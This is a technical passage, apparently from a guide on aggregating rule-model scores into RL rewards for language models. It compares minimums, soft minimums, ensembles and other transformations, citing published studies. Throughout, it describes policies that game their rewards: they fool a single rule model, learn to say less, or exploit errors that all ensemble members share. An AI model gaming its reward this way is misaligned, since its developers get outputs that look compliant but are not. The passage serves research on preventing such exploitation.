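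A large movement is a reason to inspect the responses, but it doesn't prove exploitation, because a policy may also have to change a lot to comply with a rule it has never followed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't prove a rule model is sound either.

### Rule models that report false violations

A rule model can also give low scores to answers that don't break its rule. Suppose the health assistant has a rule against unsafe medical advice, and the model for that rule gives 0.3 to any answer that mentions a dose. A full and correct answer scores 0.95 for answering the question, 0.9 for plain language and 0.3 for safety. A reply that only says to ask a pharmacist scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The full answer has the higher average, 0.72 compared with 0.70, but the pharmacist reply has the higher minimum, 0.4 compared with 0.3.

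The policy can learn from many such cases that saying less is safer, because each additional claim may get a low score from some rule model, and under the minimum a single low score determines the aggregate. An accurate rule model can also have this effect if most good responses fail its rule.

Li and colleagues tested the minimum with two rewards of this kind, each combined with correctness. One required an answer under 200 tokens, although the untrained models' solutions averaged nearly 500. The other was the negative-answer reward, which rejects about 95% of correct answers because only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution. The table gives the percentage of problems that each policy solved in at least one of four attempts.

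| Training reward | Brevity, Qwen3-1.7B | Brevity, Qwen3-4B | Negative answer, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Average of the two | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Correctness as a gate | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

With the brevity reward, both models trained on the minimum wrote about nine tokens, just enough for a bare guess. Strictly, this is not exploitation, because a lucky guess is both short and correct. The guesses raised the share of short, correct responses from 0.6% to 12.5% for the smaller model. The gated reward, which gives half credit for a correct answer and full credit if it is also short, did better at 16.4%, probably because the minimum gave no reward for a long correct solution, so the policy had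 no rewarded path from long solutions to short ones.

With the negative-answer reward, the minimum gave the larger model no credit for most correct answers, and 76% of its final answers became negative. The smaller model avoided this but learned less than it did from correctness alone. Both rewards were yes-or-no, and a graded minimum might have given the policy more to learn from. Still, the experiment shows that a minimum can fail badly even though it gives no reward for satisfying the easy rule alone.

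One remedy is to include in the minimum a rule that an empty reply fails, such as answering the question. The pharmacist reply would then lose to the full answer only if it scored low enough on that rule. Its current score of 0.4 is too high, so the safety model also needs repair.

### Two different minimums

Much of the evidence that a minimum protects against exploitation comes from ensembles, where one accurate model's low score brings down the minimum even if all the other models score the output too high. A minimum over different rules lacks this protection because each rule usually has only one model.

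Suppose a trick has an independent 30% chance of fooling each model. It then has a 0.2% chance of fooling every member of a five-model ensemble, but a 30% chance of fooling a single rule model, however many other rules there are.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, provided the main early evidence for the ensemble minimum. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer.

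The researchers compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy in two ways, one of which was best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With noisy labels, using the average led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. Ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

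Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized their average, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy optimizing the average was exploiting whichever models overrated its responses.

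### Errors that every member shares

Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model.

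The table gives results for the researchers' largest reward models, which have 3 billion parameters. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the best-of-*n* response higher than the starting policy's ordinary response. The researchers set *n* to 64 for summaries of Reddit posts and 32 for dialogue.

| Reward | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
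| Shared pretraining, average | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Separate pretraining, average | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Every ensemble beat the single model. Separate pretraining improved every result, but it helped less in dialogue than for summaries, and in dialogue, choosing the average over the minimum made a bigger difference. The minimum was slightly worse than the average in all four comparisons. It did slightly better than the average for summaries with the smallest reward models, where the researchers suspect that disagreement between members was a bigger problem.

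Ensembles could not correct errors that all their members made. In dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but lists made up roughly half of the policy's responses after training against either the ensemble or one of three of its five members alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. This is another case of a policy learning to say less, because leaving out numbers avoids getting them wrong.

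These tests averaged the members' scores. But if every member overrates a list, the lowest score is also too high, so taking the minimum would not have solved the problem.

### What later work found

Later research has clarified the theory and produced ensembles that need less computation, but their members still share errors. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network that had three final layers, and took the lowest of the three outputs. In its PPO runs, this worked about as well as the full ensemble and used less memory and time. Because the members share nearly all of the network, they should be the least able to correct each other's errors. According to the survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), a comparison elsewhere found that small separate adapters inside a shared network protected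 better against exploitation than separate final layers.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains the members on separate parts of the preference data. The members are language models rather than explicit reward models, and the method makes a response likely only if every member gives it a reasonable probability. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses, the resulting policy competes with any policy that the data covers well. The method also improved on ordinary DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The proof concerns a single set of preferences, so it doesn't carry over to different rules.

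Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three combinations Coste and colleagues tested all approximate one formula. For an uncertain score *r*, the cautious reward is

−β log(average of exp(−*r*/β))

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. The formula gives the average when β is large and the minimum when β is near zero. In between, it gives approximately the average minus the variance divided by 2β. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also warns against treating any one combination as correct, because each makes a different tradeoff between bias and variance.

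Dai and colleagues object that the models in a cautious ensemble may still all overrate unfamiliar responses, and that the ensemble may also lower the scores of familiar responses that the reward model judges well. Their method penalizes only tokens that are implausible under the reward model's training data. In their experiments, this prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives they tried. It might suit a minimum over rules, since it doesn't need a second model for each rule, but they tested it on single rewards.

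### Whether the protection carries over to rules

After describing the ensemble results of Coste and colleagues, Williams notes that his own models score different principles and writes that his method "likely also mitigates overoptimization in a similar way". His experiments compare preference accuracy and final win rates, so they don't test this conjecture.

The conjecture is reasonable for failures that several rules can detect. A nonsensical response should lose points for relevance, factuality and understandability, so the policy would have to exploit all three models at once. The conjecture is also reasonable for tricks that raise one score but lower another, such as a long disclaimer that raises the urgent-care score but lowers the one for concision.

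Taking the minimum doesn't penalize a violation that only one rule covers if that rule's model misses it. In Williams's data, judgments of sycophancy had little correlation with judgments on the other principles, so the other scores probably wouldn't make up for an error in the sycophancy model. His models also share sources of error, because they all learned from the same feedback model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and within a run they usually started from the same language model as the policy. A style that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly favors could raise many of the scores together.

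Disagreement between rule models also differs from disagreement within an ensemble. Ensemble members all estimate the same quantity, so if they score a response 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, at least one is wrong and a cautious reward is sensible. The same scores from three rule models may all be correct if the response is clear and complete but unsafe. Because rule models measure different things, a low score from one isn't evidence of uncertainty, and high scores from all three aren't evidence that each model is reliable.

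Williams cites one favorable study, by Go and colleagues in 2024, in which a language model scored separate features of a response and a regression combined the scores. This reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary preference model. The result supports splitting a judgment into parts but not taking the minimum, because the regression used a weighted sum.

### An ensemble within each rule

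A developer can restore the veto by using both minimums. Several models score each rule, a cautious combination such as the minimum turns their scores into one score for that rule, and the reward is the minimum across rules. To raise the reward by exploiting the urgent-care score, the policy has to find responses that several urgent-care models overrate at once. None of the studies above trained a policy this way, so the only support for it is the ensemble results and arithmetic.

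Using the lowest score within a rule is the most cautious choice, but it also makes false violations more common. The table compares several choices for five rules with five models each. The calculations assume that a trick fools each model 30% of the time and that each model wrongly reports a violation in 5% of good responses. Errors are independent except in the third column, where 20% of tricks fool all five models for a rule and each model is still fooled 30% of the time overall.

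| Score used for each rule | Violation gets past its rule | The same, with shared flaws | Good response fails at least one of five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Lowest of five | 0.2% | 20% | 72% |
| Second-lowest of five | 3% | 20% | 11% |
| Median of five | 16% | 21% | 0.6% |

With independent errors, taking the lowest of five scores blocks nearly every trick but rejects almost three quarters of good responses, which would strongly push the policy toward saying less. Taking the second-lowest score blocks more tricks than a single model and rejects fewer good responses. If the members share flaws, however, all three ensembles let through about a fifth of the violations, and taking the lowest score adds little protection, so it is worth making the members different before adding more of them. Learned models can be made different through separate pretraining or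 separate labels. Prompted judges need different underlying models, since rewording the instructions for one judge leaves most of its errors in place.

Taking the lowest score from each rule's ensemble also lowers graded scores. If five rules are equally satisfied and each model has a random error of 0.05, using five-model ensembles this way increases the downward bias of the minimum across rules from 0.058 to 0.098. The bias is uneven if only some rules have ensembles, because those rules will score lower and set the minimum too often. The developer should therefore set the pass mark on each rule's combined score. The developer should first correct any offsets between ensemble members, or the strictest member will always supply the lowest score.

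Using five models for each of five rules also requires 25 scores per response instead of five, or 12,800 instead of 2,560 for a step with 512 responses. A shared network with several final layers, like the one Ahmed and colleagues used, would reduce the computation but weaken the veto. A developer can also compute fewer scores by using ensembles only for rules where fooling the model earns much more reward than complying. In the opening example, using an ensemble only for the last rule brings the total to nine models. A rule that an ordinary program checks reliably doesn't need an ensemble.

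Coste and colleagues found a clear gain from a fourth ensemble member and little from a fifth, so large ensembles are probably unnecessary. If best-of-*n* sampling or a short training run reveals an exploit that works on every member, adding more members of the same kind won't help. The developer then needs either labeled examples of the exploit to retrain the members or a different kind of check for that rule.

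## Setting the soft-minimum temperature

A soft minimum limits how much of the reward depends on any one rule score, whereas an ensemble makes each score harder to exploit. The soft minimum's temperature sets how far the reward moves from the lowest score toward the average, and so how much the policy can make up for a low score on one rule with high scores on others.

### The log-sum-exp formula

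For rule scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ and temperature *T*, the usual soft minimum is

*f* = −*T* log[(exp(−*s*₁/*T*) + … + exp(−*s*ₖ/*T*)) / *k*]

This is the *log-sum-exp* form, with natural logarithms. The lower a score is, the larger its exponential, so low scores dominate the sum. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) studies the same function under the name mellowmax and shows that it approaches the minimum when *T* is near zero and the average when *T* is very large.

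If *m* is the lowest score, the largest term in the sum is exp(−*m*/*T*), so the whole sum lies between that term and *k* times that term. Taking the logarithm gives

*m* ≤ *f* ≤ *m* + *T* log *k*

The soft minimum also never exceeds the average, which is the tighter limit when *T* is large.

The derivative of *f* with respect to one score is that rule's weight:

*w*ᵢ = exp(−*s*ᵢ/*T*) / (exp(−*s*₁/*T*) + … + exp(−*s*ₖ/*T*))

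The weights are positive and add up to 1. The table shows them for a response with scores of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. For comparison, the last column gives the softmin-weighted average, which is a different formula.

| *T* | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 0.6 | Weight on 0.7 | Weight on 0.9 | Log-sum-exp reward | Softmin-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (average) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
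| 1 | 34% | 25% | 23% | 19% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 21% | 15% | 8% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Near zero (minimum) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The temperature has the same units as the scores. When scores run from 0 to 1, the soft minimum at *T* = 1 is close to a plain average. For a judge that scores from 1 to 10, *T* = 1 has the same effect as *T* ≈ 0.11 on the 0-to-1 scale.

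At very low temperatures, the exponentials can become too small for the computer to represent, which makes the logarithm fail. Asadi and Littman avoid the corresponding problem with very large exponentials by subtracting a constant from every score and adding it back at the end, which doesn't change the result. For a soft minimum, the constant should be the lowest score.

### A worst-case weighting of the rules

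At *T* = 0.1, the lowest rule has 93% of the weight, yet the reward is 0.43 rather than something close to 0.3. The reason is that the soft minimum adds a penalty for unequal weights. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026), which uses log-sum-exp in quantum computing, gives an identity that can be rewritten for rule scores as

*f* = the lowest possible value of [*p*₁*s*₁ + … + *p*ₖ*s*ₖ + *T* × KL(*p*, equal weights)]

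Here *p* is any set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the KL divergence measures how far they are from equal. An opponent choosing the weights to minimize the reward would put more weight on the low scores, but unequal weights add a penalty that grows with *T*. When *T* is near zero, the penalty is negligible, and the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score. When *T* is large, the penalty keeps the weights almost equal.

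At *T* = 0.1, the opponent's best weights for the four scores are the ones in the table. They give a weighted average of 0.32 and a KL divergence of 1.10, so the penalty is 0.11 and the total is 0.43.

Hahami and colleagues' cautious reward for ensembles uses the same formula, with the strength of the KL penalty on the policy in place of *T*. Their derivation assumes several estimates of one score, so it doesn't set *T* for scores from different rules, and the developer has to choose it.

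### When improving a rule lowers the reward

Williams used the softmin-weighted average, *f* = *w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*R*ₖ, where *R*ᵢ is a rule score and the weights are the same as before. This average leaves out the penalty for unequal weights, so its derivative is different.

Raising *R*ᵢ has two effects. It raises the rule's own contribution, and it moves weight away from that rule toward the others. The derivative of *w*ᵢ with respect to *R*ᵢ is −*w*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ)/*T*, and the derivative of any other weight *w*ⱼ is *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ/*T*. Adding up the effects gives

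∂*f*/∂*R*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ/*T* + (*w*ᵢ/*T*)(*w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*R*ₖ) = *w*ᵢ[1 − (*R*ᵢ − *f*)/*T*]

The derivative is negative for any rule that scores more than *T* above the aggregated reward *f*. In the four-score example at *T* = 0.1, *f* is 0.32, so slightly raising any of the three higher scores lowers the reward.

Suppose two responses both score 0.2 for urgent care, but one scores 0.4 for plain language and the other 0.9. At *T* = 0.1, the two formulas give these rewards:

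| Urgent care | Plain language | Softmin-weighted average | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.224 | 0.257 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.201 | 0.269 |

The weighted average is higher for the response with more jargon. The difference is only 0.023, but GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores. If these were the only two responses in the group, the clearer one would get an advantage of −1 and the other +1.

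Log-sum-exp doesn't have this defect because its derivative with respect to each score is that score's weight, which is never negative. Asadi and Littman also prove that the log-sum-exp result never changes by more than the largest change in any score. The weighted average lacks this property, and in their experiments with a two-state decision problem, it made a learning algorithm's value estimates jump between two solutions. That algorithm feeds its estimates back into itself, which doesn't happen when a developer combines rule scores once per response. But the guarantee is still useful, because errors of at most 0.05 in the rule scores can't move the reward by more than 0.05.

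Williams writes that an aggregation must be monotonic in each score, meaning that raising a score always moves the reward in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. The softmin-weighted average violates this condition when the scores are spread widely enough relative to *T*. On a scale from 0 to 1, *T* = 1 is high enough to prevent this, but it gives the lowest of the four scores only 34% of the weight.

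Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, had the same problem when training a model to find errors in mathematical solutions. The model estimates the probability that each partial solution contains an error, and these probabilities are averaged with the most weight on the highest. They derived the mirror image of the formula above and noted that the extra term can reinforce early mistakes about where the error is. Treating the weights as constants when computing the gradient removed this term and raised the average F1 score, a measure of error detection, from 62.46 to 64.31.

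Their remedy doesn't help with GRPO or PPO, because these algorithms use only the value of the reward, and the remedy changes the gradient of the weighted average but not its value. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same softmin weights to the steps of a mathematical solution, so the total over all the steps can also fall when a good step gets a higher score. Log-sum-exp is the better choice for combining rule scores, and it needs no extra inputs or computation.

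### What a higher temperature does to exploitation

In the earlier payoff example with five rules, fooling the last rule's model raised its score from 0.4 to 0.95, while real effort raised it to 0.5. These are the gains in reward with two soft minimums added:

| Aggregation | Fool the last rule's model | Comply better with the last rule | Fool the fourth rule's model | Comply better with the first four rules |
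|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Soft minimum, *T* = 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Soft minimum, *T* = 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Minimum | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

At *T* = 0.1, fooling the last model raises the combined score about a quarter less than it does under the minimum, but three times as much as complying better with the same rule does.

GRPO cancels most of this reduction when it divides by the spread. For the earlier group of eight responses, the trick's advantage is +2.54 under the minimum, +2.50 at *T* = 0.1 and +2.42 at *T* = 0.3. The advantage of the response that does better on the first four rules changes more, rising from −0.49 under the minimum to +0.44 at *T* = 0.3, so GRPO no longer discourages real work on those rules. Raising the temperature therefore lets GRPO reward an alternative to the trick, but it doesn't remove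 the incentive to use the trick.

A higher temperature also makes the reward depend less on the lowest-scoring rule's model. In the five-rule example, that rule has 94% of the weight at *T* = 0.1 and 50% at *T* = 0.3, so a small error in its score moves the reward about half as much at the higher temperature.

Large errors are harder to offset by raising the temperature. In the earlier example of a faulty safety model, a full medical answer scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, while a reply that only said to ask a pharmacist scored 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Even at *T* = 1, the pharmacist reply gets the higher reward, 0.676 versus 0.671, so the safety model needs repair whatever the temperature.

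The cost of a higher temperature is that some compensation returns. At *T* = 0.1, a response with scores of 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.44, which beats a response that scores 0.4 on all four rules. The bounds on *f* limit how far this can go. If one response's lowest score exceeds another's by more than *T* log *k*, it gets the higher reward, whatever the other scores are. This protected gap grows with the number of rules:

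| *T* | 5 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

With 20 rules scored from 0 to 1 and *T* = 0.3, high scores on the other rules can make up for almost any violation of one rule. A developer who adds rules therefore has to lower the temperature to keep the same protection.

### Stuck rules and yes-or-no verdicts

If the four health-assistant responses in the earlier group all score 0.1 for urgent care, they tie under the minimum, but a soft minimum still distinguishes them by their other scores. At *T* = 0.1, response A, which answers the question well in plain language, gets an advantage of +0.84, while response C, which has the most jargon, gets −1.68.

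However, the standard deviation of the four rewards is only 0.002. If the urgent-care scores contain random errors of 0.01, those errors outweigh the differences due to the other rules. At *T* = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.024, so most of the signal remains despite the errors. A low temperature is therefore enough to break exact ties, but a higher one is needed to break near-ties reliably.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the temperature changes the spacing between rewards but not the ranking of responses. The reward depends only on how many rules a response breaks, so log-sum-exp always puts responses in the same order as the average. For five rules at *T* = 0.1, the reward is 1 with no failures, 0.16 with one, 0.09 with two and 0.05 with three. A response that meets every rule scores far above the others, while those that fail still differ enough for GRPO to learn from them. But the formula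 treats an urgent-care failure the same as a plain-language failure unless the rules have different weights.

### Choosing a starting value

If one rule scores *d* lower than another, its weight is exp(*d*/*T*) times as large. This ratio gives a lower limit for the temperature, because part of any gap comes from noise. If two rules are equally satisfied and each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. With a gap of that size, the lower-scoring rule gets:

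- 2 times the weight of the other if *T* = 2σ
- 4 times the weight if *T* = σ
- about 1,200 times the weight if *T* = σ/5

With a temperature well below the noise, the policy therefore trains on a rule selected by chance. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a similar tradeoff in ordinary model training, where log-sum-exp combines the losses on individual examples. Tilting toward high losses gives hard examples more weight, while tilting toward low losses reduces the influence of outliers. A soft minimum tilts toward bad scores, so it gives more weight to falsely low scores as well as to real violations.

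A temperature of about twice the standard deviation of the scoring errors removes most of the minimum's downward bias. For ten equally satisfied rules whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected minimum is 0.077 below the true score. At *T* = 0.1, the soft minimum is only about 0.011 below it, by an approximate calculation. The standard deviation of the reward also falls from 0.029 to about 0.017, close to the 0.016 obtained by averaging the scores.

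The upper limit comes from compensation. The developer chooses the smallest difference in lowest scores, *D*, that high scores elsewhere must never outweigh. Keeping *T* log *k* below *D* guarantees this. The two limits together are

2σ ≤ *T* ≤ *D* / log *k*

With five rules, noise of 0.05 and *D* = 0.3, the temperature should lie between 0.10 and 0.19. If the noise were 0.1, the lower limit would be 0.20, so no temperature would satisfy both conditions. The developer would have to reduce the noise, put fewer rules under the soft minimum or accept more compensation. The factor of 2 in the lower limit is a judgment, and no experiment has tested this method of setting *T*.

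Here σ is the noise in the calibrated scores. If some rules are much noisier than others, a temperature high enough for the noisiest rule may protect the others too little, which is another reason to keep that rule in the average.

Published temperatures are a poor guide to the right value. Cheng and colleagues used 0.1 for the steps of a solution. Jia and colleagues always combined probabilities, but their best temperatures were 1.0, 0.2 and 0.03 with different models and datasets, a 33-fold range. In one of those settings, a higher temperature improved error detection on harder mathematics benchmarks but worsened it on an easier one. Jia and colleagues were training a classifier rather than a policy, so their values don't carry over, but the variation is still a good reason not to copy a default.

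A developer can compare temperatures before training by reusing one set of scored responses. For each candidate value, the developer computes the rewards and counts how often a response with a labeled violation outranks a compliant response to the same prompt. This count reflects how much the temperature lets high scores on some rules compensate for a low score on another, along with any errors in the rule models. The developer then scores the responses again and counts how many rankings change, which measures how much scoring noise affects the rankings at that temperature. The average training reward is not a sound basis for choosing *T*, because raising *T* gives the same response a higher reward whenever its scores are unequal.

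### Changing the temperature during training

The advice in this subsection is untested. One plausible schedule starts with a high temperature and lowers it later. Early on, the policy may break some rules in nearly every response, and a high temperature lets it still learn from the others. Once it often satisfies every rule, a lower temperature limits how much high scores on some rules can offset a low score on another.

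The opposite schedule may also make sense. If the rule models become less reliable as the policy changes, a temperature that suited the original noise may later be too low. Basing changes on measurements is probably safer than basing them on the step count. The developer can lower *T* when groups often contain responses that pass every rule, and raise it if repeated scoring shows more noise.

Any temperature schedule makes the reward curve misleading. Lowering *T* from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the reward for the four example scores from 0.55 to 0.43, even though the response is the same. Logging the reward at a fixed temperature as well prevents this drop from being mistaken for worse behavior. In PPO, the value network also has to relearn its reward predictions after each change.

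### Capping the weight of one rule

The worst-case formula can limit the effect of one rule model's error by capping every weight at, say, 50%. An error of 0.1 in one score then changes the reward by at most 0.05, and the reward still never falls when a score rises. Clipping the softmin weights and then taking their weighted average could let a higher score lower the reward.

With a cap of 50% and no penalty for unequal weights, the formula gives the average of the two lowest scores, or 0.45 in the four-score example. This is a version of Conditional Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) connects this measure to log-sum-exp.

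In the five-rule payoff example, the same cap reduces the gain from fooling the last model from 0.35 to 0.20. But it also halves the gain from real compliance, from 0.10 to 0.05, so fooling the model now gains 4 times as much as complying, up from 3.5 times. The cap limits the damage from an error, but it also weakens a hard requirement, because the second-lowest score supplies half the reward. It makes the most sense for a rule whose model is noisy but has no known exploit.

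A developer can also start from unequal weights and penalize departures from them. Halving a rule's starting weight relative to the others has the same effect on the ranking as adding *T* log 2 to its score, or about 0.07 at *T* = 0.1. This adjustment shrinks as *T* falls, so unequal starting weights can't protect against a noisy rule when the soft minimum is close to the minimum. As with schedules, no experiment has tested caps or unequal starting weights for combining rule scores.

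### Other curves between the average and the minimum

Summing −exp(−*s*/*T*) over the rules ranks responses in the same order as log-sum-exp, because the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking. Several other aggregations also sum transformed scores, so the curves of their transformations can be compared directly. The table shows how many times more a small improvement counts for a rule at 0.2 than for a rule at 0.8.

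| Aggregation | Relative value of a small improvement at 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Average | 1 |
| Inada-inspired transformation, threshold 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Geometric mean | 4 |
| Soft minimum, *T* = 0.3 | 7.4 |
| Soft minimum, *T* = 0.1 | About 400 |

The *geometric mean*, which Williams also tested, gives the four example scores a reward of 0.58. Each rule's weight is proportional to one divided by its score. The geometric mean has no temperature, and it offers little protection until a score gets close to zero. If any score is zero, the whole reward is zero, so clear violations clipped to zero would all tie. Just above zero, tiny errors would matter a great deal. The scores also have to be nonnegative. Multiplying one rule's scores by a constant doesn't affect the ranking, but adding a constant does, so the geometric mean still needs calibrated offsets. Wang and colleagues' sum of log probabilities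 ranks responses the same way as a geometric mean of those probabilities.

A *lower quantile* takes a score near the bottom of the list instead of the lowest. Williams set the fraction at one third, which makes the reward the fourth-lowest of 12 scores. The policy can then break three rules completely without penalty, so the method is unsuitable for hard requirements. Averaging the lowest third of the scores would at least penalize every violation among them. A low quantile makes more sense within an ensemble for one rule, like the second-lowest of five scores in the earlier comparison.

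The *Inada-inspired transformation* comes from Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. In economics, the Inada conditions describe a good whose first units matter enormously and whose later units matter less and less. The transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor β and a curvature γ. A score *r* becomes

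- β(*r* − τ) if *r* is at or below the threshold
- [(*r* − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) if *r* is above it, or log(*r* − τ + 1) when γ = 1

The researchers trained Gemma 2B with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added it to the unchanged helpfulness score. The best settings on validation data were β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, so negative harmlessness scores counted double and positive ones had diminishing returns.

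Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 on both. Both have a plain sum of 1. After the transformation, the first scores 0 and the second about 0.91.

A larger Gemma model compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the new policy won 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. With ties counted as half a win, the harmlessness figure was 61%. Setting β back to 1 severely reduced helpfulness, because the policy often avoided answering. Removing the diminishing returns made little difference.

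These results support penalizing low scores more heavily, but they don't show that this particular curve is needed. The plain sum gave harmlessness no extra weight, so simply increasing its weight might have produced some of the gain. The threshold is also hard to interpret because a score of zero has no fixed meaning when the model is trained only on comparisons. Below the threshold, the penalty is linear, so two extra points of helpfulness always offset a one-point drop in harmlessness, whereas with a soft minimum each further drop in a score lowers the total by more than the last.

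### Weighting criteria that score low across a group

Focal Reward, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, also gives more weight to low-scoring criteria, but it sets the weights once for each group of responses. It first ranks the responses using ordinary weights. For each criterion, it then calculates a saturation *P* between 0 and 1, which is the average score across the group, with better-ranked responses counting more. The new weight is

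original weight × (1 − *P* + ε)^γ

Here ε is a small constant and γ is 2 by default. Focal Reward rescales the weights to keep their original total, then ranks the responses again. If we ignore ε, a criterion with a saturation of 0.4 gets 36 times the weight of an equally important one at 0.9. The method also has a temperature, but it controls how much the better-ranked responses count, not how the rules combine.

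For the three models tested, Focal Reward beat the best fixed weights by an average of 1.4 to 2.5 points across six benchmarks, and the Min-Score baseline by 5.1 to 7.6 points. The pass rate was 5 to 10 points higher than with fixed weights on the criteria that were hardest for the untrained models, and changed by less than one point on easy criteria. Responses were also shorter.

The gain depended on updating the weights. On the four general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.6 with Focal Reward, 46.0 with the weights frozen at their initial values, and 46.1 with equal weights.

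These results support training more on weak criteria, but Focal Reward, like Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights, can give too little weight to a rare violation. Suppose seven of eight responses score 0.9 for urgent care and one scores 0.1. If all eight count equally, urgent care has a saturation of 0.8 and gets only a quarter of the weight of a criterion with a saturation of 0.6.

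## Comparing the aggregations in a trial run

A developer can calculate how each aggregation ranks a fixed set of responses, but not which responses the policy will learn to write. Finding that out takes training runs that differ only in the aggregation. Few published comparisons include the minimum, and their results conflict.

### One preference model per principle

The closest test is MORLAIF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from AI feedback), which Williams published in 2024. He fine-tuned a language model on example conversations and had it write pairs of responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. For each pair and each principle, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the response that better met the principle, with instructions to ignore all other qualities. Williams trained a separate preference model on the choices for each principle,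 then combined the models' scores into the reward for PPO.

The paper gives the number of principles as 12 but lists 13: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. Williams compared seven aggregations of their scores: a weighted sum (with weights he fitted to human preferences), the minimum, the softmin-weighted average, a lower quantile, the median, the *n*th root of the product, and the average minus a penalty for variance.

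The policies were GPT-2 in three sizes, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. Williams first checked how often each combined score was higher for the response that people had preferred in HH-RLHF. He left out the variance penalty. The other six aggregations did about equally well, and all beat a single preference model trained in the usual way.

He then compared the trained policies by having GPT-4-Turbo choose between their responses. For GPT-2-medium, every aggregation produced a much better policy than the single preference model did, but the differences between aggregations were "indistinguishable from noise". He didn't repeat this comparison of aggregations with the larger policies. People recruited online also made about 8,500 judgments, but only of policies trained with the weighted sum or a single preference model, not the minimum.

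### Why the aggregations may have looked alike

One possible explanation is that the principles were correlated. If a good response scores well on everything, every aggregation ranks it first. Williams found fairly strong correlations between some principles, though not for sycophancy. A rough calculation shows how much correlation it would take to hide a difference. Suppose a response has 12 normally distributed scores on a common scale, and every pair of scores has the same correlation:

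| Correlation between rule scores | Response pairs that the average and the minimum order differently |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 8% |

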